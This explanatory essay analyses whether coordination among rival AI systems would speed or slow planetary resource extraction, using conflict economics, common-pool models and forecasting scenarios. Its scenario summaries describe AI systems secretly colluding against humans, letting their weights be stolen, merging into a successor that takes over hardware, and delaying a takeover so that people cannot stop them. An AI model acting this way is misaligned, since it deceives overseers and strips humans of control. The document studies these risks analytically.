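# Whether coordination among AI systems would accelerate planetary resource extraction

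## The question and the three main answers

In discussions of advanced AI, planetary resource extraction means using a large part of the Earth's minerals, energy and land for machines, power plants and computers. It would begin as ordinary mining and manufacturing. If AI systems directed the work and robots carried it out, it could grow far larger than today's economy. Several AI systems with different goals might share control of that industry, and it is an open question whether they would build faster by working together or by competing. The answer affects how long people would have to notice a dangerous expansion and stop it.

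### What it would mean for AI systems to control industry

Control has two parts. One is operating the machines, such as driving the excavators, running the furnaces and assembling the parts. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argued that AI would be able to do this soon after it could do all the thinking work that people do, since a system able to do every remote job could also steer a robot. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so capable mechanical arms have existed for decades but have lacked a cheap controller. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder did not think that the AI systems of August 2026 were close to this level.

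The other part is deciding what the machines build. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how AI systems could come to make those decisions while people stay formally in charge. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones where an AI acts as central planner. It uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct human workers in every detail of factory construction. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The AI still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

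More than one such system could exist because more than one company or state is trying to build them. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a scenario that changes some of the assumptions of *AI 2027*, has three American companies within a month of one another and a Chinese company about six months behind. It concludes that more companies at the frontier would mean a wider variety of powerful models, each with its own tendencies.

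The answer depends on how many distinct sets of goals AI systems have, rather than on how many copies are running. Software is easy to copy, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. *AI 2027* describes 300,000 copies of one model at work and treats them as a single collective, on the ground that they are far less divided into factions than any human organisation. Goals could differ because training went wrong in different ways in different laboratories. They could also differ when training went right, since, as Hammond and colleagues note, AI agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

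Writers disagree about how many separate AI systems to expect. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes a "singleton", one AI that controls everything, from an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems and from a world of almost infinitely many. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of AI Futures Project, recorded in September 2025, dealt with the case of a few systems, all far more capable than people, that control the robot armies and much else. Coordination matters most in this case, because a singleton has no rival to coordinate with and very many systems would presumably find a joint plan much harder to enforce.

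### Basic terms

Coordination means that AI systems with different goals follow a joint plan that each can rely on the others to keep. Two systems running neighbouring copper mines would be coordinating if they shared one smelter and neither built a spare in case the other cut off access. A coalition is a group of AI systems that coordinate. It need not include people or other AI systems. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* form one when they secretly agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

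Friction is the output and time that AI systems lose to fighting, arming, guarding, bargaining and mistrust between them. *AI 2027* estimates a small part of it. In one branch of the story, American hacking and the threat of it slow the Chinese laboratory by about 25%, partly because the laboratory has to test each dataset many times for sabotage. The figure is the scenario writers' guess and concerns AI research, not mining, but it illustrates how a threat can reduce output even when no attack succeeds.

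The industrial buildout is the expansion of mines, factories, power supply and machines. The usual measure of its speed is the doubling time, which is how long an economy or its stock of machines takes to double. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion*. Because growth compounds, an economy that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, while one that doubles every twenty years grows twofold.

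Growth of that kind would require self-replicating industry, meaning automated industry that can make all its own machines and so grow without human labour. Robots would mine and smelt ore, then use the metal to build more robots and smelters. Today's economy cannot manufacture workers, so extra factories would stand empty. According to Binder, this is the main reason people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of their investment on replacing what has worn out. Binder estimated that without this limit, physical output could double roughly every year.

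### Three degrees of coordination

AI systems could coordinate loosely or closely, and the difference matters because each arrangement removes a different amount of friction.

The loosest form of coordination is a truce. The parties stop fighting because neither expects to win alone, and the peace lasts as long as that stays true. In the later scenario by AI Futures Project, an American model, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then strikes a bargain with the leading Chinese model. Each would do best to cooperate while that benefits it and to defect once it could seize power by itself. Neither ever reaches that position, so the bargain holds. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both models work side by side in a joint organisation. This arrangement is closer to a truce than to the corporate merger the scenario compares it to, because the two models keep separate goals, later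 claim separate shares of outer space, and are bound by mutual dependence. A truce spares the parties the losses of open conflict but leaves each with good reason to keep arming and guarding itself.

An enforced treaty adds a mechanism that detects and punishes breaches. In the same scenario, the AIs turn to one when a third AI, on the American side, joins the bargaining. Mutual dependence is no longer enough by then, because one side might soon become strong enough to dispose of the other. The three AIs agree to divide space among themselves and to design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Consensus-1 has to run on special chips, which take nearly a year to manufacture in sufficient number. In the meantime, they enforce the deal by shutting down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the high-speed links between the remaining chips, which throws the economy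 into disarray. Enforcement can therefore cause heavy friction itself, at least at the start, and this treaty ultimately imposes a speed limit on AI development.

In a merger, a single agent replaces the parties and pursues a compromise between their goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the choice to the one two companies face. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities, while merging avoids some of these problems. One branch of *AI 2027* ends in a merger. The American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor, which takes over the hardware on both sides (it is also named Consensus-1, though here it replaces its makers rather than just policing them). Cheating during the handover would be very risky, because a side that broke the deal when its own replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure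 as well as all of its adversary's. Once the merger is complete, there is no rival left to guard against.

General claims about how "coordination" affects the speed of extraction can therefore be misleading. The case for faster extraction is strongest for a completed merger and much weaker for a truce, because under a truce the AI systems continue most of their guarding against each other.

### The argument in five steps

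The argument that a coalition would transform the Earth faster, and so leave people less time, runs as follows:

1. Large industrial projects need secure cooperation among the parties that control their inputs.
2. Rival AI systems lack secure cooperation.
3. A coalition would supply it.
4. The coalition would use the gain to build faster.
5. People would then have less time to respond.

Authors rarely set out this whole argument in one place, and the support for its premises comes from work mostly about other subjects. The best support for the need for cooperation (1) is economic. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others; an aluminium smelter, for example, needs ore, electricity and machining. Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that most factories take one to two years to build, so whoever builds one has to rely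 on suppliers and neighbours for that long before it produces anything. On the mistrust between rivals (2), Hammond and colleagues list trouble in making credible commitments among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail, since it can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. The idea that AI systems could overcome this mistrust (3) owes much to Wei Dai, who suggested in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that they would coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can.

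These three premises are about what AI systems could get done separately and together. The claim that a coalition would build faster (4) is about motive, so evidence for the other three can't establish it. A coalition that no longer had to fear its members could use the resources this freed to build more mines, or it could just as well use them to proceed more cautiously. In *AI 2027*, the leading American AI cares more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years later would only slightly reduce what it could eventually reach, while a rash move might let people stop it for good. Its merged successor also waits unusually long before it turns on humanity, but its factories keep spreading over the planet the whole time. An AI could therefore be patient about seizing power but not about building, or the reverse.

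The last step (5) concerns people rather than AI systems. It depends on their reaction time, which runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous buildout until they can no longer stop it. Faster building would shorten that time if everything else stayed the same, but a coalition might also change how early the signs appear.

### Three answers

One view is that coordination would speed up extraction. Friction between powerful AI systems would be large, because each would have to guard its mines and power plants against opponents as capable as itself. A coalition that removed this friction would use the machines freed from guarding to extract more resources. People who hold this view accept all five steps.

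The opposing view is that rivalry speeds extraction. An AI system or a country that holds back while others expand soon falls behind in production and military power, so even parties that would prefer to go slowly have to keep up. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories of this kind, in which humanity dies out as a result of AI technology although no single agent is the cause. A coalition could end the race and wait, so people who hold this view reject the motive premise (4).

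A third view is that physical limits set the pace. However well AI systems coordinated, they could not build faster than machines can copy themselves, and they would eventually run into limits such as waste heat, which all energy use produces. Poor coordination would then slightly shift the date of each stage without changing the general course.

The views overlap more than this division suggests. Binder is a source for two of them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the self-copying calculations, covers both thermodynamic speed limits and why competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. A person could also think that rivalry drives the early buildout, when a lead is worth most, and that physical limits set the pace later.

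The three answers differ on three points of fact. The first is whether owners who fear losing a resource leave it untouched or rush to extract it. There is plenty of historical evidence on this, because people have mined, drilled and logged under varying degrees of secure ownership. The second is how AI systems behave when they work together. The only evidence so far comes from experiments and early deployments, with systems much weaker than the ones in the argument. The third is how much warning people would get, which depends on what a buildout looks like from outside in its first months and who is in a position to see it.

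## The case that coordination would speed extraction

Friction between rival AI systems could slow the buildout. Rivals use some of their output to arm and guard themselves. An owner may not build a plant it fears losing, and projects can stall when too many parties have a say in them. AI systems may have ways of establishing trust that people lack, which could let them avoid these problems.

### Arming, guarding and war damage

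A short formula gives a sense of scale:

growth = (1 − a) · A − d

Here A is the yearly output per unit of capital (machines, buildings and power plants), a is the share of output that goes into conflict, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out or breaks each year. The formula assumes that all output not used for conflict becomes new capital. With A = 0.8 and d = 0.1, an economy without conflict grows at a continuously compounded rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year. That is close to the pace Binder estimated for an economy that reinvests half its output.

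| Conflict share (a) | Yearly loss of capital (d) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 70% | 1.0 years | 10 years |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 68% | 1.03 years | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 46% | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 10% | 6.9 years | 69 years |

The variable d represents war damage. In the bottom row, sabotage and bombing destroy a further 20% of all capital every year. In an economy that spent nothing on arms, the same damage would lengthen the doubling time only from 1.0 to 1.4 years, so destruction does the most harm where arming has already used up much of the growth. With a at 0.5 and d at 0.4, growth stops.

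These large effects would occur only if rival AI systems spent a far larger share of their output on conflict than countries at peace do. Modern states at peace spend a few per cent of their output on armed forces. If rival AI systems spent 3%, ending their rivalry would shorten each doubling by about two weeks, which hardly matters.

### How much rivals would spend

Contest models, which economists use to study arming, lawsuits and lobbying, give a reason to expect high spending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the standard version. Applied to AI, it runs as follows. Two equally strong systems want the same ore deposit, worth R. They build arms worth G₁ and G₂, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of all the arms. The expected payoff to system 1 is

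V₁ = R · G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁

System 1 gains from adding arms as long as one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by more than one unit. It stops where the derivative of V₁ with respect to G₁ is zero:

R · G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = 1

System 2 faces the same condition with the labels swapped, so both choose the same amount, G. The condition then reduces to R / (4G) = 1, and each spends R/4. Together they spend half the deposit's value, yet each has the same even chance of getting it as if neither had armed. They can't simply agree to stay unarmed, because even a tiny force would take the whole deposit from an unarmed rival.

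When n equal rivals compete for a prize R, each spends (n − 1)R/n² on arms, so together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Three rivals spend two-thirds of it and ten spend nine-tenths. They can spend this much without ever fighting, because arms also determine how much each side can demand in a peaceful settlement.

A prize is a stock, while the conflict share a is a fraction of yearly output, so converting one to the other needs care. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a second model in which rivals split their resources between production and arms, then contest everything they produce. Two equal rivals put half of their resources into arms, which corresponds to a = 0.5 if they contest each year's output afresh. Extending the calculation to n rivals gives (n − 1)/n again. If only 60% of output can be seized, the simpler model gives two rivals a conflict share of about 0.3.

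A coalition could speed up extraction even if some AI systems stayed outside it. If two of three equal systems merged, the share spent on arming, a, would fall from two-thirds to a half, and the doubling time would fall from 4.2 years to 2.3. The outsider would have only half the coalition's resources, but this would not reduce arming further. In the model, a poorer rival arms as heavily as a richer one as long as it has more than a third of the richer one's resources, because it has more to gain from seizing output than from producing it.

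The result depends on strong assumptions: the rivals are equally productive and indifferent to risk, they choose their arms at the same moment, a unit of arms takes a unit of output to make, and no authority or agreement binds them. Less decisive weapons reduce spending. If doubling one's arms relative to the rival's multiplies the odds of winning by only the square root of two, two rivals together spend a quarter of the prize instead of half. An advantage for defenders also reduces spending. If the holder of a mine would win nine times out of ten against an equally armed attacker, the two sides together spend only 18% of what the mine is worth.

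Success may also depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio, an alternative Hirshleifer analysed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. In that case, the basic model has no equilibrium in which each side settles on a fixed amount of arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victories. The figure of one half is therefore better read as a possible order of magnitude than as a forecast.

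*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) argues that the costs of conflict among people, including lawsuits and lobbying as well as weapons, are considerably larger than the losses economists usually attribute to taxes and trade barriers. It attributes differences in these costs between places to legal protection, state capacity and cultural norms. AI systems with no court above them would lack much of this protection. But states have no world government above them either, and most still keep military spending to a few per cent of GDP. Something short of a full coalition, such as strong defences or fear of retaliation, could presumably limit what AI systems spend on conflict too.

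### Hold-up and divided control

Insecurity can also slow growth by changing what owners build. Suppose a fixed smelter yields 0.8 units of output a year for each unit invested. A less efficient smelter mounted on trucks yields 0.6, but it can leave when a rival approaches. If the owner thinks the yearly chance of losing the fixed smelter is above 20%, the mobile one is the better investment. If every owner made that choice, A would fall to 0.6 and the doubling time would rise from 1.0 to 1.4 years, even if no rival seized anything.

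This is the hold-up problem, and oil fields under insecure ownership provide a test of how far people behave this way. Hold-up may matter less in a very fast buildout than in ordinary industry. A human-owned plant that returns 10% a year is not worth building if it faces a 10% yearly risk of seizure, but a machine that repays its cost in fifteen months can tolerate considerable risk. Assets that take the longest to build would be the most exposed, since a half-finished dam or reactor can be lost before it produces anything.

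Hold-up can occur without force. An AI that builds a smelter next to a rival's power station must then pay whatever the rival charges for electricity. A promise of fair prices would help both sides, but the rival gains by breaking it once the smelter is built. The safe response is for the smelter's owner to build a second power station. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that parties may choose self-sufficiency, even though it limits what they can produce, because enforcing trade across a border costs too much. If a fifth of all capital consisted of duplicates like this, A would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. With a conflict share of 0.3, the doubling time would then be two years.

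Some projects need every party's cooperation. Suppose a railway costs nothing to run, and the number of trains per day is 12 minus the total toll. An AI that owns the whole line and sells passage to others earns most by charging 6, and 6 trains run. If five AI systems each own a stretch and set their tolls separately, each charges 2, the total comes to 10, and only 2 trains run. Each owner ignores the traffic that the other four lose because of its toll. An AI that owned both the line and the freight would charge itself nothing and run all 12 trains. Outright vetoes are worse, because a single refusal stops the project. If five parties each have an independent 80% chance of consenting to a dam, it goes ahead about one time in three.

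Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued more generally that when monopolies in different industries merge, they can charge each other efficient prices, which allows trades that high prices would otherwise have blocked. Companies run by people can exploit this only up to a point, because the costs of coordinating staff grow faster than the number of staff.

### Why AI systems might escape these costs

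Dai proposed in 2008 that two AI systems could merge into a successor that would pursue a weighted average of their goals and receive all their information and physical assets. If one system wanted telescopes and the other wanted computers, the successor might give 60% of the weight to telescopes and 40% to computers. Dai thought merging would suit AI systems better than it suits companies. Merged companies take on lasting agency costs because their managers and workers pursue their own interests, and a successor with a single set of goals would avoid those costs.

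On Dai's account, a new machine would also be easier to trust than an existing AI, because both sides can watch its construction from the start. To rely on an existing AI's promise, a partner has to know which program it is really running, and the AI could show one program while running another. Minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one combined goal while a trusted third party checks the result. Dai noted that this could stall when only two groups are left, because there would be no third party.

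Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) argued that two AI systems that are rational by the usual standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into another such system yet agree to merge into one that breaks those standards. This makes the successor's design harder to predict but does not rule out a merger.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person for instance, could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. People in an organisation monitor each other, hide information and compete for position largely because they want different things. Copies with the same values would have less of this friction, without any need to merge goals, and could just ask one another for the truth. The argument supports the case for fast growth under a single set of goals better than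 under a coalition, because friction between systems with different goals would remain until one took over or they merged.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that shared values would remove most of the difficulty of coordinating. In the discussion with Dai, Shah recalled working in large companies where the problem had been a plan too big and complex to understand. Explaining such a plan takes a lot of work even when everyone wants it to succeed. Dai answered that a single owner could run its divisions almost like separate companies and step in only where joint action helps. Shah objected that the owner would have less evidence about which divisions work badly if they no longer competed with outside firms, but guessed that this loss was small. Shah eventually agreed that clashing interests cause significantly more waste than the other problems. Dai remained somewhat doubtful because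 the economist Robin Hanson had said that coordination can be poor even when values match perfectly.

Shah and Dai also disagreed about whether such concentration would happen. Shah argued that laws already stop many mergers that companies want, and that no process like natural selection favours efficient countries, because inefficient ones do not vanish. Dai replied that countries compete for military power, diplomatic influence and prestige, and that any which refused to centralise would fall behind. Shah accepted that direct military competition would create this pressure. If so, rivalry between countries would help bring about single control, which makes rivalry and single control harder to separate than the case for a speed-up suggests.

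### Which causes of conflict would remain

Whether inspection and merging would be enough depends on why rational parties fight in the first place. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the observation that war is wasteful, so both sides should prefer some deal to fighting. Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives the winner everything. At even odds, war is worth $30 to each, so any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better for both. Fearon showed that such deals exist under broad conditions and argued that rational parties miss them for essentially two reasons: private information and commitment problems. (He allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide, but found this less convincing, since side payments can usually make up the difference.)

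Private information causes war because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and gains by exaggerating them. If both expect certain victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Reading each other's code would help AI systems judge resolve, since each could see whether its rival would carry out a threat. It would help less with judging strength, because a program need not reveal how many robots its owner has hidden in a mine, and disclosing a full inventory would show an enemy where to strike. AI systems would therefore still have some reason to conceal and bluff.

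A commitment problem arises when one side would later gain by breaking the deal. Fast growth could make this much worse. Suppose two AI systems are equal today, but one doubles its industry every year and the other every year and a half. After six years the faster one has four times as much industry and, if arms follow industry, an 80% chance of winning a war. In Fearon's example, where two sides divide $100 and war costs each of them $20, war would then be worth $60 to the faster system and nothing to its rival. A promise to keep dividing the $100 evenly would not hold, so the slower system might prefer to fight now, while war is still worth $30 to it. Fearon used this reasoning to explain preventive wars between states, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives commitment problems the larger role in the danger of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

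A jointly built successor is a strong remedy for this, because after the handover neither party exists as a separate power that could break its word. It works only if the parties finish before the balance of power shifts too far, and they still have to agree on how much weight the successor gives each side's goals. In Fearon's example, both sides prefer any split between $30 and $70 to war, so they still have a $40 range to bargain over. Torges argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that intelligence alone does not settle such disputes. One AI might insist on an equal split and another on the split with the largest total benefit, and either might have bound itself to reject anything less so that others could not exploit it. Looking for a neutral rule would create another bargaining problem, because every rule favours someone.

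Torges expected such clashes to be more likely between systems that different developers had trained separately, and compared them to people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. The comparison is suggestive at best, and Torges acknowledged that reasonable AI systems might agree through discussion on a rule both could accept.

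AI systems that form a coalition without merging may also dispute how to share the gains. If they can commit in advance to a way of sharing them, larger coalitions lose less to conflict, and a single coalition of everyone is the most efficient. Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that this generally doesn't hold when members still dispute the shares and settling those disputes uses up resources. A coalition of all the AI systems could then waste more than several smaller ones.

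The most serious obstacle is probably verifying the successor's goals. A neural network's goals are spread over a huge number of numerical weights, so a partner cannot simply read them. If both sides build the successor together, they know which machine is running, but they also need to know what goals it will pursue. People face the same problem when they try to make an AI safe, and *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) argues that an AI would face it too. In Gans's model, whoever switches on an AI loses all of its resources if that AI is stronger, has different interests and seeks more resources than its maker controls. An AI that foresees this loss declines to build such an AI. A merged successor would be stronger than its makers and would already hold everything they own, so their only protection would be to get its goals right.

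In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, Adele Lopez answered that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would overcome obstacles like this, perhaps by learning to interpret each other's workings. That may well be true of systems far beyond human ability, but it gives less support to the view that a coalition would form early in the buildout, when a change in speed would most affect how much time people have to react.

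### Robots that can both guard and build

The contest model treats arms and productive capital as separate, but a general-purpose robot that can defend a factory can also help build one. Some of what the model counts as conflict spending would therefore add to output in quiet periods. If half of it did, a conflict share of 0.5 would slow growth no more than a share of 0.25, and the doubling time would be 1.4 years instead of 2.3.

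How far this goes depends on how much warning an attack would give. With a week's notice, robots could pour concrete until the alarm and then take up their posts, but with only a few minutes' notice, many would have to stay on guard all the time. Missiles, bunkers and spare power lines produce nothing in either case. The objection therefore reduces the likely speed-up from coordination but doesn't eliminate it. It also means that an AI could prepare for conflict partly by building more mines and factories, so rivalry could increase extraction as well as hinder it.

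## The case that rivalry speeds extraction and coordination would slow it

An AI that leaves ore in the ground can't count on finding it there next year if a rival can dig it up first. If that risk determines how fast AIs mine, a coalition whose members had stopped competing could mine more slowly.

### Digging before a rival does

A common-pool resource is a stock that several parties can draw on, and whatever one takes is gone for the rest. Examples include minerals on the deep seabed and any deposit that no AI can keep the others out of. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled how rivals use such a stock, with international fishing disputes in mind. Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, restated the model in a form that also covers minerals.

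Let y be the stock at the start of a year, and q₁ and q₂ the amounts that two AI systems take from it. Then

next year's stock = (y − q₁ − q₂)^α

The exponent α describes regrowth. If 1 stands for the natural maximum and α is 0.9, a remainder of 0.5 grows back to 0.54. Ore does not grow back, so its α is 1. Each AI values an amount q at ln q, so doubling its take always adds the same benefit. It counts next year's benefits at a fraction β of this year's. The share that the parties take depends only on the product αβ. Suppose αβ is 0.9, which for ore means that each AI cares 90% as much about next year as about this year.

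A single owner compares taking one more tonne now with leaving it. Taking it is worth 1/q, the slope of ln q. Leaving it enlarges the remaining stock R by a fraction 1/R, so the owner can take that fraction more in every later year. This is worth 1/R each time, weighted by 0.9 for next year, 0.81 for the year after and so on. The weights add up to 9, so the tonne in the ground is worth 9/R. The owner stops digging when the two values are equal:

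1/q = 9/R, so R = 9q

The owner takes one part and leaves nine, which is 10% of the stock a year.

Two rivals do the same calculation, and each stops when the remaining ore is nine times its own take. But now both of them are taking. The stock consists of nine parts left and one part for each rival, eleven in all, so together they take 2/11 of it, or about 18%. With ten rivals there are nineteen parts and they take ten of them, about 53%. For N rivals the share is

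N(1 − αβ) / (N − (N − 1)αβ)

Each of the ten ignores the benefit to the other nine of the ore it leaves, though none is greedier or less patient than the single owner. Under a joint plan they would count that benefit and return to taking 10% a year between them. Extracting half the ore would then take six and a half years, compared with eleven months under full rivalry.

Expected growth in demand widens the gap between rivalry and coordination. Masoudi and Santugini found that when one party's future demand rises, its rival extracts more now, while parties on a joint plan all extract less to save the stock for later. With the numbers above, if one of two rival AI systems will value ore twice as much from next year on, the other raises its take from 9.1% to 9.5% of the stock. Under a joint plan, the other system would cut its take by almost a third.

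Patience matters as much as the number of rivals. If αβ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, a single owner takes 1% a year and ten rivals take about 9%. Ten very patient rivals (0.99) would therefore use up the ore more slowly than one moderately patient owner (0.9).

The model also assumes that each AI looks only at how much ore is left and ignores who took too much last year. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the parties respond to past behaviour and worked out when the result is efficient. Lindner and Strulik (2004), in *Social Fractionalization, Endogenous Property Rights, and Economic Development*, did something similar for rivals who share capital and threaten to return to full rivalry if anyone cheats. Their formula implies that if two rivals discount the future at 10% a year, cheating benefits a rival only if it can continue for about nine and a half years before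 the other responds. A truce with decent monitoring might therefore be enough to slow extraction, without a treaty or a merger. The threat would do little to deter an AI that expected to eliminate its rivals before they could punish it.

### Competition for power

Rivals may also hurry because they care about how their industry compares with everyone else's. Binder expected the countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output for this reason. Binder's doubling time of roughly a year is for an automated economy that reinvests everything, and reinvesting only half lengthens it to 20 months. If one of two equal AI systems reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, after five years the first has grown 32-fold and the second eightfold, so the first has four times as much industry. If both reinvest half, they stay equal and each is as safe from the other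 as if both had reinvested everything, but they have only a quarter as much industry. Neither can bring about that outcome alone.

Binder applied the same reasoning to restraint by governments. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gives up the technology and China does not, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years, so Binder predicted that "someone would say yes".

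Competition has pushed people to use land more intensively before, as Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes in its account of the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their populations grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Probably few of them would have chosen this.

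Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such an outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. A defensive advantage would not require a coalition, because an AI that could hold its territory against a much larger attacker would have no military reason to match the attacker's growth. Rivalry therefore forces faster extraction mainly where an AI with more industry can conquer one with less.

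Competition today also leaves states some room to make choices that weaken their position. Assadi gives the example that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although this probably makes them less competitive. Rival AI systems would presumably have less room, because a country that grows 1% a year more slowly than its neighbour takes decades to fall far behind, while an AI that doubles every 20 months instead of every 12 would take only a few years.

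### The race between AI companies

AI companies may already be in a race of this kind. They and their suppliers of computing power spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. The spending alone does not prove that fear of rivals drives it, since companies would also build to serve paying customers. Statements from people inside the companies are better evidence. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

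Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement and that subscriptions are less valuable when progress is slower than it would be under competition. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Hindustan Times reported that they also do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, which the July statement described as very difficult.

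Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that the work didn't need to wait for a waiver. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

The plaintiffs and the companies' leaders disagree about whether the companies are allowed to slow down together, but both assume that competition produces a faster pace than an agreement would. This supports the rivalry view among human competitors, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems that control mines. Companies can lose investors and customers to competitors, and the dispute is about the pace of AI development, not construction. Antitrust law would also do little to restrain AI systems that controlled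 most of the world's industry.

### Why a secure coalition could wait

A coalition with no rivals left could delay without fear of being overtaken. It could use the delay to test its machines or check that a jointly built successor had the right goals. If it expected to use the resources of space for a billion years, a ten-year wait would take up only a hundred-millionth of that time, so waiting would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about that much.

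The same delay looks enormous in absolute terms. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that about a hundred trillion potential human lives are lost for each second that colonisation of the surrounding supercluster of galaxies is delayed, even counting only biological humans. At that rate, a ten-year delay would lose about 3 × 10²² potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and realistic delays last for years or decades. On his figures, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point. A coalition of AI systems could do the same calculation with whatever it values in place of human lives.

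The calculation depends on the coalition caring as much about the distant future as about next year. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success if it builds now. With no discounting, almost any improvement in that chance justifies a ten-year wait. If the coalition discounts the future at 1% a year, the wait has to raise the chance of success above 99.4%. At 10% a year, no improvement is enough, because even certain success in ten years is worth only 39% as much as success today.

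An AI may act impatiently even if it values the future as much as the present. If it faces a 10% chance each year of losing everything to a rival, it has about the same reason to hurry as an AI that cares 10% less about each successive year. A coalition that ended this risk would make its members more patient without changing what they want. This is probably the best argument that coordination would slow extraction, because it does not assume any unusual goals.

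Whether an AI builds at once or waits also depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose that building at once gives it a 60% chance of controlling all industry and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, while waiting guarantees it half. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it builds at once, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. If value rises only with the square root of the amount, it waits, since the guaranteed half is worth 0.71 and the gamble is still worth 0.6. An AI whose goals could be fully satisfied with half the world's industry would have even less reason to gamble.

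A patient coalition could still build quickly. Making machines is an investment, and patient agents invest more because they are more willing to give up benefits now for larger ones later. The coalition would slow the buildout only while delay made it safer. Once it had nothing left to learn or check, it would have good reason to build quickly. Waiting also has dangers, since people might discover the coalition or train a new AI that could challenge it.

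### When rivals share machines

The fish war treats the stock as a gift of nature. A shared power grid or chip factory is different, because it grows only if its users put output back into it. Lindner and Strulik analysed this case and found that shared capital grows at

growth = A − d − nρ

As before, A and d are output and wear per unit of capital. There are n rivals, who discount the future at rate ρ. A single owner withdraws a fraction ρ of the capital each year for its own purposes and invests the rest of the output. Each rival also withdraws a fraction ρ of the capital, so total withdrawals are n times as large. An AI might withdraw capital by running shared computers for its own projects or by moving machines to a site that only it controls.

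With A = 0.8, d = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives the growth rates below. The ore column comes from the fish war model with αβ = 0.9.

| Independent users | Ore taken per year | Growth of shared industry per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or a full coalition) | 10% | 60% | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 25% | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 53% | −30% | never |

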